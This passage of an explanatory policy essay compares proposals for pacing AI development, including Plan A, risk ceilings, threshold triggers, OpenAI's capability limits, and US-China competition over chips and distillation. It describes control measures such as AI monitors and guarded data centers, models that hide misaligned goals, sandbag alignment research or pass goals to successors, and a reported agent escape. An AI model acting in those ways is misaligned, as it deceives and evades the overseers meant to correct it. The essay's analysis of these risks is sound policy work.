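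| Mid-2030s | The ceiling stops rising at about the level of top human experts |
| Around 2040 | Governments give AI the final say over some powers of the state, and superintelligence follows |

Existing companies would do the training in monitored data centers, and people everywhere could use the results. Astral Codex Ten describes the goal as going as fast as possible without compromising safety. Most of the improvement would come from using more chips, while regulators held back new algorithms. A large model that reasons in readable English is probably easier to keep safe than an equally capable smaller one that reasons in neuralese.

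The governments would stop at expert level because they could probably still contain AI that strong. Today's alignment methods might mostly work on it because it would be fairly similar to today's models. If they didn't, the plan would rely on control, which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to. The models would run in guarded data centers with slow outside connections. AI models from other companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people, and other teams would constantly test the security. According to Astral Codex Ten, none of these measures would contain a superintelligence.

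In the scenario, billions of copies of these models work on alignment during the pause and succeed by about 2040. Governments then give AI the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Political leaders still make everyday policy, but the AI would refuse to help with a coup or an unprovoked nuclear strike.

The 2040 date for superintelligence is partly a storytelling choice, and Astral Codex Ten allows for a date as late as 2100 if the AI needs the time. In their summary of a July interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) note that governments could also extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Plan A could therefore end in a halt, though with far more capable AI than MIRI would accept.

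### A ceiling on risk

Plan A limits what AI can do. In its August 2026 proposals for the United States, the AI Futures Project also suggested limiting risk directly, which it considers the best of its four options if a government can carry it out well. Several outside assessors would have the same access to a company as its employees do. Each would study the company's safety case and estimate the chance that its work over some coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company's average to stay below a ceiling.

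The project's example is the full-speed scenario that Gan borrowed, which lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI permanently takes over. The project thinks a risk ceiling could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, it puts the corresponding ceiling at roughly 1% a month each. The numbers fit if every company runs a separate 1% risk in each of the 18 months:

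1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) = 1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%.

On the same assumptions, the full-speed risk of 75% is about 2.5% per company per month.

This calculation leaves out the delay that the ceiling is meant to cause. If companies slowed down to meet it and the period lasted 30 months, the same 1% a month would add up to 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a ceiling below 0.6% a month. A regulator would therefore do better to set a total for the whole period and divide it up, because with a fixed monthly ceiling, slower progress could increase the total risk permitted. The calculation also assumes the companies' risks are independent. If a shared flaw in their methods endangered all three at the same time, the total over 18 months could be as low as 17%.

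Even a 1% risk is extraordinarily high. The Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread evenly over a month, a 1% risk is about 14,000 times that hourly rate, and the failure would be the permanent loss of human control rather than the loss of an aircraft. The project still expects companies to struggle to get down to 1% during an intelligence explosion. They might need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and internal rules strict enough to convince an assessor that managers would follow those plans.

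A risk ceiling gives companies better incentives than a compute cap. If a company catches its model trying to pass on its goals to its successor, a risk ceiling gives the company a reason to withdraw the model until it has fixed the problem, whereas a cap only limits how fast the company can continue. Under a risk ceiling, companies could also agree to use safer algorithms that were only a tenth as efficient, since all their risk scores would improve.

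But this approach depends on the risk estimates. METR's Frontier Risk Report, the closest existing model for this kind of assessment, contained no numerical estimates of risk. Assessors would first have to agree on what counts as a takeover. They could use an early sign, such as a company's chief executive losing the ability to shut down a data center, but that is vague. If they chose something unmistakable, such as a billion deaths, governments might have lost the power to respond long before it happened. Companies would also press assessors for low estimates, and an estimate for the next few months gives companies little reason to do safety research that takes years.

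### Acting only when a threshold is crossed

IFP would encourage companies to move staff and compute to serving customers or to safety work only after automated research crossed a risk threshold. The government would first have to specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what point. Some of the freed resources could also go toward protecting society from the effects.

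AI could still improve much faster under this policy than it does today. IFP worries that full automation could produce weekly or even daily jumps like Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities far exceeded those of earlier models. IFP also hopes that a specific threshold would make compromise easier. Someone who doubts that automated research will ever cause such jumps gives up little by agreeing to act if it does.

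Until then, IFP recommends only measures that would be worthwhile even if automated research proved harmless and that do not disadvantage cautious companies. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability.

IFP has not said what the threshold should be. Slow measurement could also delay the response. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, enough time for five months of ordinary progress if AI were advancing at twice the usual pace. Mowshowitz likes conditional agreements in theory but doubts that anyone would honor them, because AI developers have crossed many supposed red lines with little hesitation. A law with automatic consequences would be harder to ignore than a promise to reconsider, but IFP has so far proposed incentives rather than orders.

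### Altman and Brockman's call for limits

On November 30, the day Amodei published his second essay on pacing, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also called for rising limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. In a statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and as people became more capable.

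Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the tokens that actually come next in a sample of *n* tokens, its perplexity is

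(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/n).

On perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would score 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Regulators could easily compare models if every company used the same text. But perplexity does not reflect how much better a model performs when it has longer to think, or how easy the model is to monitor.

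Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes what anyone could enforce now, but the second principle would be strict if a government adopted it, because a company that could not demonstrate its safeguards would have to stop. Constantin reports that in September OpenAI suspended both training and tests of its strongest models after an agent escaped. The company says this hurt its competitive position. It might not do so again while its rivals kept going, so the proposal needs someone to enforce it.

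### Why keep moving?

People who prefer rising limits doubt that a ban would last long enough. Astral Codex Ten cites arms control agreements as precedents. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but tensions over Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023, and the last one expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. One Plan A author estimates a 35% to 40% chance that an international AI agreement would collapse or lose much of its effect within five years. At that rate, an agreement would have about a 15% chance of surviving 20 years.

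If an agreement fails after a few years of gradually raising limits, governments have the safety research that better AI did in the meantime and some experience with models closer to the dangerous level. If it fails after a halt of the same length, they have what people achieved with older models. Supporters of a halt reply that the taboo on human cloning has held for decades, so a ban need not weaken at a constant rate. However, that taboo has faced less pressure than a ban on AI would, because human cloning has never been a trillion-dollar business and no country has feared losing a war without it.

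Enforcement would also get harder with time, as better chips and algorithms let small computing clusters do what takes a huge data center today. MIRI's proposed research ban is meant to slow these advances. In a reply to a reader of Mowshowitz's review, the Plan A team estimated that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, and about a 10% chance of reaching expert-level AI undetected before 2040. A halt could last well past 2040, which would give hidden projects more time to work.

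AI could also do alignment research itself. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might plausibly solve it in a few years. He does not think anyone could do it in three months. Researchers may have to stop several times to change a model's design or restart a training run, and safe methods may take longer than unsafe ones.

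This argument is weakest where it assumes the AI is trustworthy, because researchers would have to rely on AI to work out whether they can rely on it. Plan A's control measures are meant to make the first round of this work safe, but they can't ensure that it is honest. A deceptive model could do mediocre alignment research without trying to escape, and people might not notice. Some supporters of a halt also think the kinds of work AI is good at are not what holds alignment research back.

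AI that advances in steps keeps producing benefits. In Plan A's scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and medical research speeds up with it. A reviewer who largely endorses the plan expects 30% to 60%, still far beyond anything in history. Better AI might also reduce other dangers, such as pandemics or nuclear war. Each year of delay lowers the risk from AI but leaves people exposed to those dangers for longer, so even someone who cares only about survival would eventually want AI development to continue. Astral Codex Ten estimates that this point is decades away, not centuries.

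Séb Krier, the critic of Plan A's disclosure rules, argues that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint from the halt's supporters. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the reverse is true. Governments could raise the ceiling more slowly or stop, but they could not reverse every step. As a commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan points out, nobody can make research secret again after publishing it.

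### Why stop instead?

Under Plan A, regulators would have to decide many times, over a decade and for dozens of companies, whether a more capable model was safe enough. A halt needs only the rule that nobody trains a stronger model without very wide agreement that it is a good idea. Supporters of a halt think governments are much more likely to manage this than to keep getting fine judgments right, especially because Plan A has no settled rules for telling a good safety case from a bad one.

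Suppose regulators make 100 such decisions. To keep the total chance of disaster below 15%, they could approve a disastrous model no more than about once in 600 decisions. A record of correct decisions would not prove that their error rate was that low. Kokotajlo himself warns that a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needs to. A regulator could therefore see a long run of apparent successes before the first failure, and have no chance to learn from that failure.

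Each increase in the limit would also strengthen those who want the next one, because AI companies and chipmakers would be richer and far more of the economy would depend on them. By 2036–37 in Plan A's scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and most of the others live on a dividend funded by AI. A government could still refuse to raise the limit again, but it would find it very hard to withdraw AI that people already relied on, even if that AI turned out to be dangerous. A halt would interrupt this process while the companies are still weaker, and a fixed limit is easier to defend than one that has already been raised several times.

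Growth could also help an agreement survive, because people who receive the dividend have a reason to support the deal that produces it. A halt offers voters safety but little money, and the reviewer who expects slower growth thinks this would make it less politically stable. The same reviewer doubts that a halt could work like the ban on cloning, since the line between forbidden AI research and ordinary computing is much less clear. The reviewer also thinks that slowing progress tenfold would require intrusive surveillance, much of it done by AI.

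Some people object to where Plan A ends, however carefully it gets there. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* calls a handover of power to AI in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent", and also thinks a simpler halt would have fewer ways to fail. Part of this objection is about timing. Mowshowitz would prefer a slower handover than the scenario describes, and says that its authors would too. But proof that an AI is trustworthy will not persuade someone who thinks people should never give up the final say, and better evidence of safety makes the handover they oppose more likely.

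Some people worry that any path to superintelligence concentrates power, and the AI Futures Project partly shares this worry. If one company aligned superintelligence first, a handful of people could have the world's only army of superintelligent AI for some months. Plan A's remedy is to publish research and let dozens of companies catch up, so that no chief executive or president is far ahead. This does little to address the fear that AI as a whole will replace humans as the main power in the world, even if thousands of people own it. One commenter on Mowshowitz's review expects people to lose control once there are a million AI models at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, whatever the regulations. If so, the mid-2030s pause would come too late, and only an earlier halt would help.

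### If the agreement breaks down

Companies would keep adding chips throughout Plan A's pause. Tom Davidson is sympathetic to the plan but argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that these chips would make a breakdown of the pause much more dangerous. Total compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, according to the plan's figures. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

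| Deal breaks down in | Growth in compute | Speed of an intelligence explosion | One that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 5² = 25 times as fast | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 5⁴ = 625 times as fast | About 14 hours |

A country that broke the deal could also start using every published algorithm that regulators had banned. Many companies would have caught up by then, so more of them would be able to try.

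Plan A proposes to deal with this problem through what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, which is supposed to keep the plan reversible. In Davidson's description, the United States would put nearly all of its data centers in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running. If one side cheated, the other would cut off permission and destroy the data centers, returning both to roughly the compute they had before the deal.

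Davidson doubts that this would work. An explosion might be over before anyone detected it, and the cheating country could copy its models elsewhere before losing its data centers. Davidson worries most that the injured country would choose not to respond, because it would lose its own data centers in return. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from attacking first in nuclear deterrence would here stop it from punishing a cheat. To prevent quick rebuilding, the injured country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. As one fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI carry out the destruction without human approval, but this is unlikely to reassure anyone who already objects to the handover.

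The reviewer mentioned earlier replies that speed may not be the main source of danger. Knowledge about alignment when the explosion begins could matter more, and people would have learned a lot during the deal. People and AI would also have some say over how fast to go. This reply is stronger for 2033 than for 2040, because a company could still apply what it knew to a new model in two weeks, but in 14 hours it would have to rely almost entirely on existing safeguards.

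Davidson tentatively prefers that governments instead stop the construction of chip factories and data centers and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. That avoids the buildup, but models might have to use neuralese sooner, and hidden projects could steal the software more easily than they could acquire chips. Davidson's main argument is that this choice is easier to reverse, because governments could add chips later if software proved too risky but would struggle to get rid of chips they had already built.

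A halt would have the same problem if chip production continued while training stopped, because a breakdown would be just as sudden. A halt would be clearly safer than Plan A in this respect only if it also froze or reduced the supply of chips, which would give up much of the growth.

### The authors' own odds

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo may no longer hold that view. Lawfare's introduction to an interview with him says he explains why he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

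Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but he supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. Overall, he thinks researchers will not solve alignment in time.

The team's other estimates are harder to reconcile. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's review, it puts the chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens before 2040 at about 50%. But if the rate stayed constant after the first five years, the 35% to 40% estimate for that period would imply a figure above 60% for 2029 to 2040. Either the deal becomes more stable as it ages, which one author thinks is possible because better AI could help enforce it, or different people made the estimates on different days.

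If half of these deals fail or weaken badly, a total risk of 15% means that at most 30% of those failures end in catastrophe. Yet the project's August example put the risk of an unrestrained takeoff at 75%. Its members may expect most failures to be partial, or to come after AI has made a lot of progress on alignment. But Davidson's argument suggests that late failures could be the worst, in which case 15% is too low.

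The 40% in the August example refers to what the United States might achieve by acting alone, with much less time, and not to Plan A.

### Disagreements of fact

The choice depends largely on how soon superintelligence could arrive. Mowshowitz, who expects it soon, says that people who don't should oppose Plan A and anything like it, because it would have real drawbacks and only imaginary benefits. They should oppose a halt for the same reason. They would have the least reason to object to IFP's threshold, since they would expect nobody to cross it.

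People who agree that superintelligence is close still disagree about how long an agreement would last, how dangerous its failure would be, and how often regulators would misjudge a model. An invented example shows how these estimates affect the choice between a halt and advancing in steps. Suppose that either kind of agreement has a 50% chance of failing before researchers solve alignment, and that everything goes well if it lasts. If the chance of catastrophe is 75% when the race resumes after a failed halt, a halt has a total risk of about 38%. Suppose also that advancing in steps produces enough safety research to lower the chance of catastrophe after a failure to 55%. Advancing in steps is then safer than a halt if the chance that regulators approve a disastrous model is below about 14%.

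That allowance changes quickly with the assumptions. If a halt would fail 60% of the time rather than 50%, steps would still be safer even if regulators had up to a 24% chance of disaster. If the extra chips cancel out the safety research, so that failure is as dangerous after steps as after a halt, the allowance is zero. The AI Futures Project and supporters of a halt can therefore agree that AI is extremely dangerous and still reach opposite conclusions.

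Past treaties are only a rough guide to how long an agreement would last, and nobody can safely test what happens when one fails. Governments could, however, start measuring regulators' judgment now. They could give assessors a mix of sound safety cases and ones with deliberately hidden flaws, some of them written by AI, and count how many of the flawed ones the assessors approve. If assessors missed even a few in a hundred flawed cases, a plan that relies on them to approve one model after another would be very hard to defend.

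## Slowing down in one country while others continue

A national limit binds only the companies that a government can regulate. If the United States slows its developers, Chinese ones can keep going, and companies that American regulators cannot inspect may still build dangerous AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defense think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them. China therefore gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up.

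How much weight this objection deserves depends on the size of the American lead and on how far Chinese developers rely on American progress.

### Measuring the lead

American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Most such estimates measure how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score.

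Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend heavily on the test. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index but only about a month and a half behind on the index of another testing firm, Artificial Analysis. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, and K3 is especially good at coding. K3 did much worse in a British and American government test of hacking ability, scoring 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

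Rankings also change quickly. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, after American companies released newer models.

Some reports give the AI gap between the US and China as a percentage, which makes it look small. Caixin Global (2026) cites 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. On Epoch AI's index, K3's estimated score of 155.5 was also about 3% below the 161 that scaling01 estimated for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI finds that the frontier gains 14 points a year, so that 5.5-point difference represents almost five months of progress.

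A government planning a halt needs to estimate how long Chinese developers would take to reach the point where the Americans stopped. scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, in late December, 8.6 months later. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave 11 months. These projections are longer than the backward-looking estimates because Mythos Preview was a large step up, and less certain because they extend a trend into the future.

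### Why a halt would slow China too

The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The difference comes from the help that Chinese developers get from American companies. They use algorithms that Americans discovered and train on the output of American models, a practice called distillation.

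To distill a model, a developer sends it hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of output from American models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would have no better ones to distill.

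The blog post *America First* suggests that slowing American models alone might slow AI progress worldwide, even without a treaty. It calls the idea speculative because nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American ones. It also suggests that companies could slow their public releases while continuing their internal work. That would protect the American lead but barely slow automated AI research, which is the main reason for slowing down.

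The one-year estimate could be too long or too short. Chinese developers could keep distilling from the halted American models, so they might lose little speed until they had nearly caught up. They have also invented methods that American companies now use. But scaling01's projections of roughly nine to 11 months are for Chinese developers who can still copy American work. If losing that help slowed them at all, a year would be a cautious estimate.

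### A budget of about a year

The AI Futures Project concludes that a national slowdown can buy at most a year or so. A simple model shows how a government might spend that time. Let *L* be the American lead, measured in months of progress at full speed, and *R* the part of it that the government wants to keep. Let *v* be the speed of Chinese developers during an American halt, as a fraction of their present speed. Suppose they now progress as fast as the Americans, and that their speed falls in proportion as the Americans slow down. The total delay available is then

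*D* = (*L* − *R*)/*v*.

With a six-month lead and a year to catch up, *v* is 0.5. It would range from one third for a four-month lead to two thirds for an eight-month lead.

In this model, the government gets the same total delay however it spreads the slowdown. It could halt research for a year or hold it to half speed for two. At half speed, American companies would make 12 months of progress over those two years, while Chinese companies, working at 75% of their present speed, would make 18 months of progress and erase the six-month American lead.

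| Situation | Lead | Chinese speed during a halt | Delay if the US gives up its whole lead | Delay if it keeps three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the AI Futures Project's range | 6 months | 50% | 12 months | 6 months |
| Chinese developers need no American help | 6 months | 100% | 6 months | 3 months |
| The US has already stopped distillation | 15 months | 100% | 15 months | 12 months |
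| China steals the newest American weights | 0 | Any | 0 | 0 |

The third row adds seven months to a lead of eight, based on an industry estimate of what stopping distillation would gain. The calculation assumes that a halt would not further slow developers who can no longer copy American models. The effects of stopping distillation and of a halt overlap, so a government cannot count on both a much longer lead and a large slowdown in China.

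Dean and Larsen's 15% cap would cause a delay of about a year, which would use the whole budget in the first row. Amodei's waiting period of two to five months would fit well within it. Keeping three months in reserve halves the budget, but some reserve seems necessary because a new training run takes time and American officials may learn late that China has drawn close.

The AI Futures Project would want the United States to speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The government would then need good information about Chinese models, including unreleased ones, and IFP recommends that intelligence agencies collect more of it. Even with perfect information, the United States would be racing at a more dangerous level of capability than when the slowdown began, and its smaller lead would leave less time for caution.

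This is an argument for saving the time until it matters most, but poor security complicates the choice. A foreign government can probably steal the weights of American models now, so if companies race to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. If they slowed down early and used the time to protect their weights, the United States could end up with a longer lead in superhuman AI, and the slowdown would set it back less than the table implies.

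### Extending the lead

IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, and that this gives it a lead of roughly eight months. American and allied companies produce 50 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The advantage in actual use is smaller because China gets foreign chips through approved sales, smuggling, orders placed with foreign factories through front companies, and rental from cloud providers abroad. The White House has said that Moonshot trained K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

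IFP wants Congress and the Commerce Department to close these routes. It supports the MATCH Act, which would extend controls on immersion lithography equipment, an important type of chipmaking machine, to all of China. Another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would put into law limits on selling the best chips to China. IFP thinks such measures could raise the compute advantage to well over 100-fold and add several months to the lead.

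IFP would counter distillation by letting American companies share information about suspicious accounts without fear of antitrust lawsuits, and by having CAISI help write common safeguards. Chip controls would also help, because a small model learns less from a large one than another large model would. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, thinks the United States probably cannot stop distillation completely. Since distillation replaces only part of the training process, he would deny Chinese companies the compute they need for the rest.

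To protect model weights, IFP recommends guidelines for security strong enough to resist foreign governments and a prototype government facility that meets them. RAND estimates that a small proof of concept would cost $37 million to $50 million, very little compared with what companies spend on training. IFP would also speed up grid connections and create special data center zones in communities that volunteer in return for guaranteed benefits. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so its power supply could eventually erode the American advantage in chips.

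IFP expects a US lead over China of more than two years in the best case. Anthropic estimates 12 to 24 months if the government acts on both chips and distillation. Both estimates may be too high, because Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competition and IFP's seven-month figure for distillation also comes from the American industry.

In November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that new American rules on overseas data centers and stronger blocks on distillation were delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases and expects that to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If progress slowed as much as releases did, Chinese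 speed during a halt might fall from 50% to 25% in the first row of the table, which would double the delay available. But Moonshot's forecast is for a complete cutoff, which smugglers would try to prevent.

Chip policy also affects the race far more than existing safety laws. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that disclosure and testing rules add about 1% to the cost of training, and that the next round of demands might add another 1%. Together, these would reduce a tenfold US compute advantage to about 9.8-fold, while selling advanced chips to China could reduce it to about twofold.

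This defense works for laws like SB 53, but not for strict caps. If American companies cut research from 66% to 15% of their compute and Chinese companies did not change their share, a tenfold American advantage in research compute would fall to about 2.3-fold, nearly as large a loss as Astral Codex Ten predicts from chip sales. Anyone who wants a strict cap therefore has a strong reason to want tight export controls too.

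### Models that anyone can download

Moonshot published K3's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI finds that the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. An American rule that keeps a dangerous model off the market for longer than that may achieve little if an equally capable Chinese one is available. IFP expects models as capable as Mythos to be widely available to Chinese organizations by the end of 2026, but is unsure whether the developers will release the weights.

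Open-weight models, which anyone can download, could also undermine a waiting period. Suppose an American company has to wait nine months before using its own new models for research. A foreign open-weight model four months behind the frontier could then be better than any of its own models that the company is allowed to use. The rule would therefore have to cover every model a company uses, whoever built it, as the AI Futures Project's version does. If the wait were 60 to 90 days, the company's own older models would probably still be better than the foreign one.

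The US government keeps some influence over these models because K3 is too large to run on an ordinary computer. According to the Council on Foreign Relations interview, it needs advanced chips in the cloud, almost all of them made by American companies. Cloud providers could refuse to run a particular model for large customers, but a government with its own data centers would not need them. IFP would respond by using the months before dangerous capabilities spread to fix software vulnerabilities and prepare for biological attacks.

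### Does China think it is losing?

Plan A assumes that China will want a deal because it would otherwise fall hopelessly behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, doubts that Chinese leaders will agree. China leads in many areas, including electric cars, batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. An eight-month lag in AI models may not persuade a rising power to accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history, even if the lag would be decisive.

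Outside assessments give Chinese leaders some grounds for confidence. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026) rates China and a group of advanced economies around the G7 as equal in AI models, but rates the G7 group as dominant in chips and cloud computing. China may also care less about having the best model. According to Astral Codex Ten, China's strategy is to stay close behind in models and win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. A country with that strategy has little reason to make concessions in exchange for an American slowdown.

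One of Plan A's authors replied that the argument for China joining becomes much weaker if China catches up, or fails to realize that a gap of a few months could be fatal, but that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. This is a fair point about motives, though a deal needs both countries to want it at the same time, and neither will seek one if each believes it is winning.

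Fear of AI itself might be a more dependable motive than fear of losing. In September, China's state security minister warned that AI threatened the country's political security and made cyberattacks easier. A government that fears hacking by AI agents has some reason to limit them, although the AI Futures Project worries more about other risks.

### From a national limit to an international one

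The AI Futures Project hopes that American limits would lead to international ones. China might introduce similar rules because it also wants AI to be safe, and the two countries could later turn their rules into a formal agreement. Even if China did not respond at first, American regulators would gain auditing experience that they could use in a later deal. An international agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time, because it would not depend on the American lead.

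After Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said "joint guardrails" were needed but did not say what they were, while China's account of the meeting called for keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that neither side put this in a written statement.

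None of these results limits AI training. IFP would use the dialogue for preparation, with the two countries writing common guidelines for managing automated AI research and discussing which verification tools each would accept. American and Chinese companies set a small precedent in 2024, when they signed the same voluntary safety commitments in Seoul. IFP also wants other countries with national AI institutes to take part, because American and Chinese developers both use large data centers abroad.

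A crisis might force the governments to act before that work is finished. Countries spent three years negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and two more bringing it into force, which is longer than almost any estimate of the American lead in AI. If a president suddenly became convinced that AI was about to improve itself beyond human control, the response would probably look more like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days.

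Such a scramble might last two to four weeks. The president would ask the leading American companies to sign a charter that let them and the government check one another. The president would also seek an interim deal with China, which might stop the most dangerous training runs for about three months. Officials would have little time to learn to trust new verification hardware, so they would rely on spies, satellites, export records and inspectors at the few data centers large enough to matter. Both governments would then put far more money and people into building the tools for a lasting agreement.

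If the United States pauses AI development, its lead over China shrinks only while China continues. It would therefore negotiate from a stronger position at the start of a slowdown than at the end, when China would have nearly caught up and have less reason to sign. The AI Futures Project hopes that China might follow the American example, but waiting for that could use up the lead that would make a deal attractive.

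Chip controls create a similar problem. IFP and Anthropic think a longer lead would help the United States engage with China on safety. Chinese leaders, who have warned against "new historical injustices" in AI, could instead see safety talks as another attempt to hold their country back. The United States might offer to relax some controls in exchange for inspections, but it would then give up part of the lead that would protect it if the deal collapsed.

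A transition could also fail after both sides had agreed. Without verification tools, the two governments might have to keep most of their AI chips switched off, a loss neither would accept for long. The interim deal could expire before the permanent one was ready, leaving both countries with more chips than before. The governments would also need a way to settle disputes about which research was too dangerous. In Plan A's scenario, the American president and Xi disagree over continual learning, and threaten and shout at each other until they agree to ban it. The critique objects that countries sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes this way. Plan A's author replied that muddling through with more information would still be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals.

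## Legal powers, decision rules and abuse

A president would need legal authority over American AI developers to slow them down, or to promise China that they would slow down. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that the government could require a slowdown almost immediately, though some of the project's proposals might need Congress. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, its members argue that the president can already use the Defense Production Act to take over a company, or use export controls to block its models and destroy its revenue.

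According to legal sources, the president has fairly clear power to demand information from AI companies, but the power to redirect their computing is disputed. No federal statute was written to limit AI research.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). Reason (2026) notes that President Biden's 2023 reporting order relied on the part of the act that lets the government collect information from industry. Another president could probably use the same part to ask companies how they divide their compute, which would provide some of the information in SB 27's monthly reports.

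A cap on research would need a stronger power. The Act also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. According to Lawfare, the government used this power during the Korean War to ration aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production.

To justify a cap, the government would have to show that less AI research promotes the national defense. When it rationed copper, it did so to give weapons factories more of it. Supporters of a cap could argue that a data center is a facility, and that moving its chips from research to customers is a kind of rationing. A complete pause would be even harder to describe as allocation, because it might leave chips idle.

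The law firm Jones Walker calls the allocation power largely untested since the Korean War, so it is unclear how a court would rule. According to CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, such extraordinary tools may be better suited to an emergency. By that reasoning, the power would suit a short halt after a disaster better than a cap that lasts for years. The Act also expires unless Congress renews it, and as of February 2026 the latest extension ran only through September of that year.

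The government has already threatened to use the Act against an AI company, but for the opposite purpose. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concludes that the legality of such an order depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the law's ambiguities help both sides. Within a week, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Wittes and Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Pentagon Designates Anthropic as a Supply Chain Risk*, thought might face legal challenges.

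People who want a president to use the Act for safety should take this case seriously. If courts read the allocation power broadly enough to let one president limit dangerous research, another could cite the same rulings to make a company remove its safeguards.

### Emergency powers and export controls

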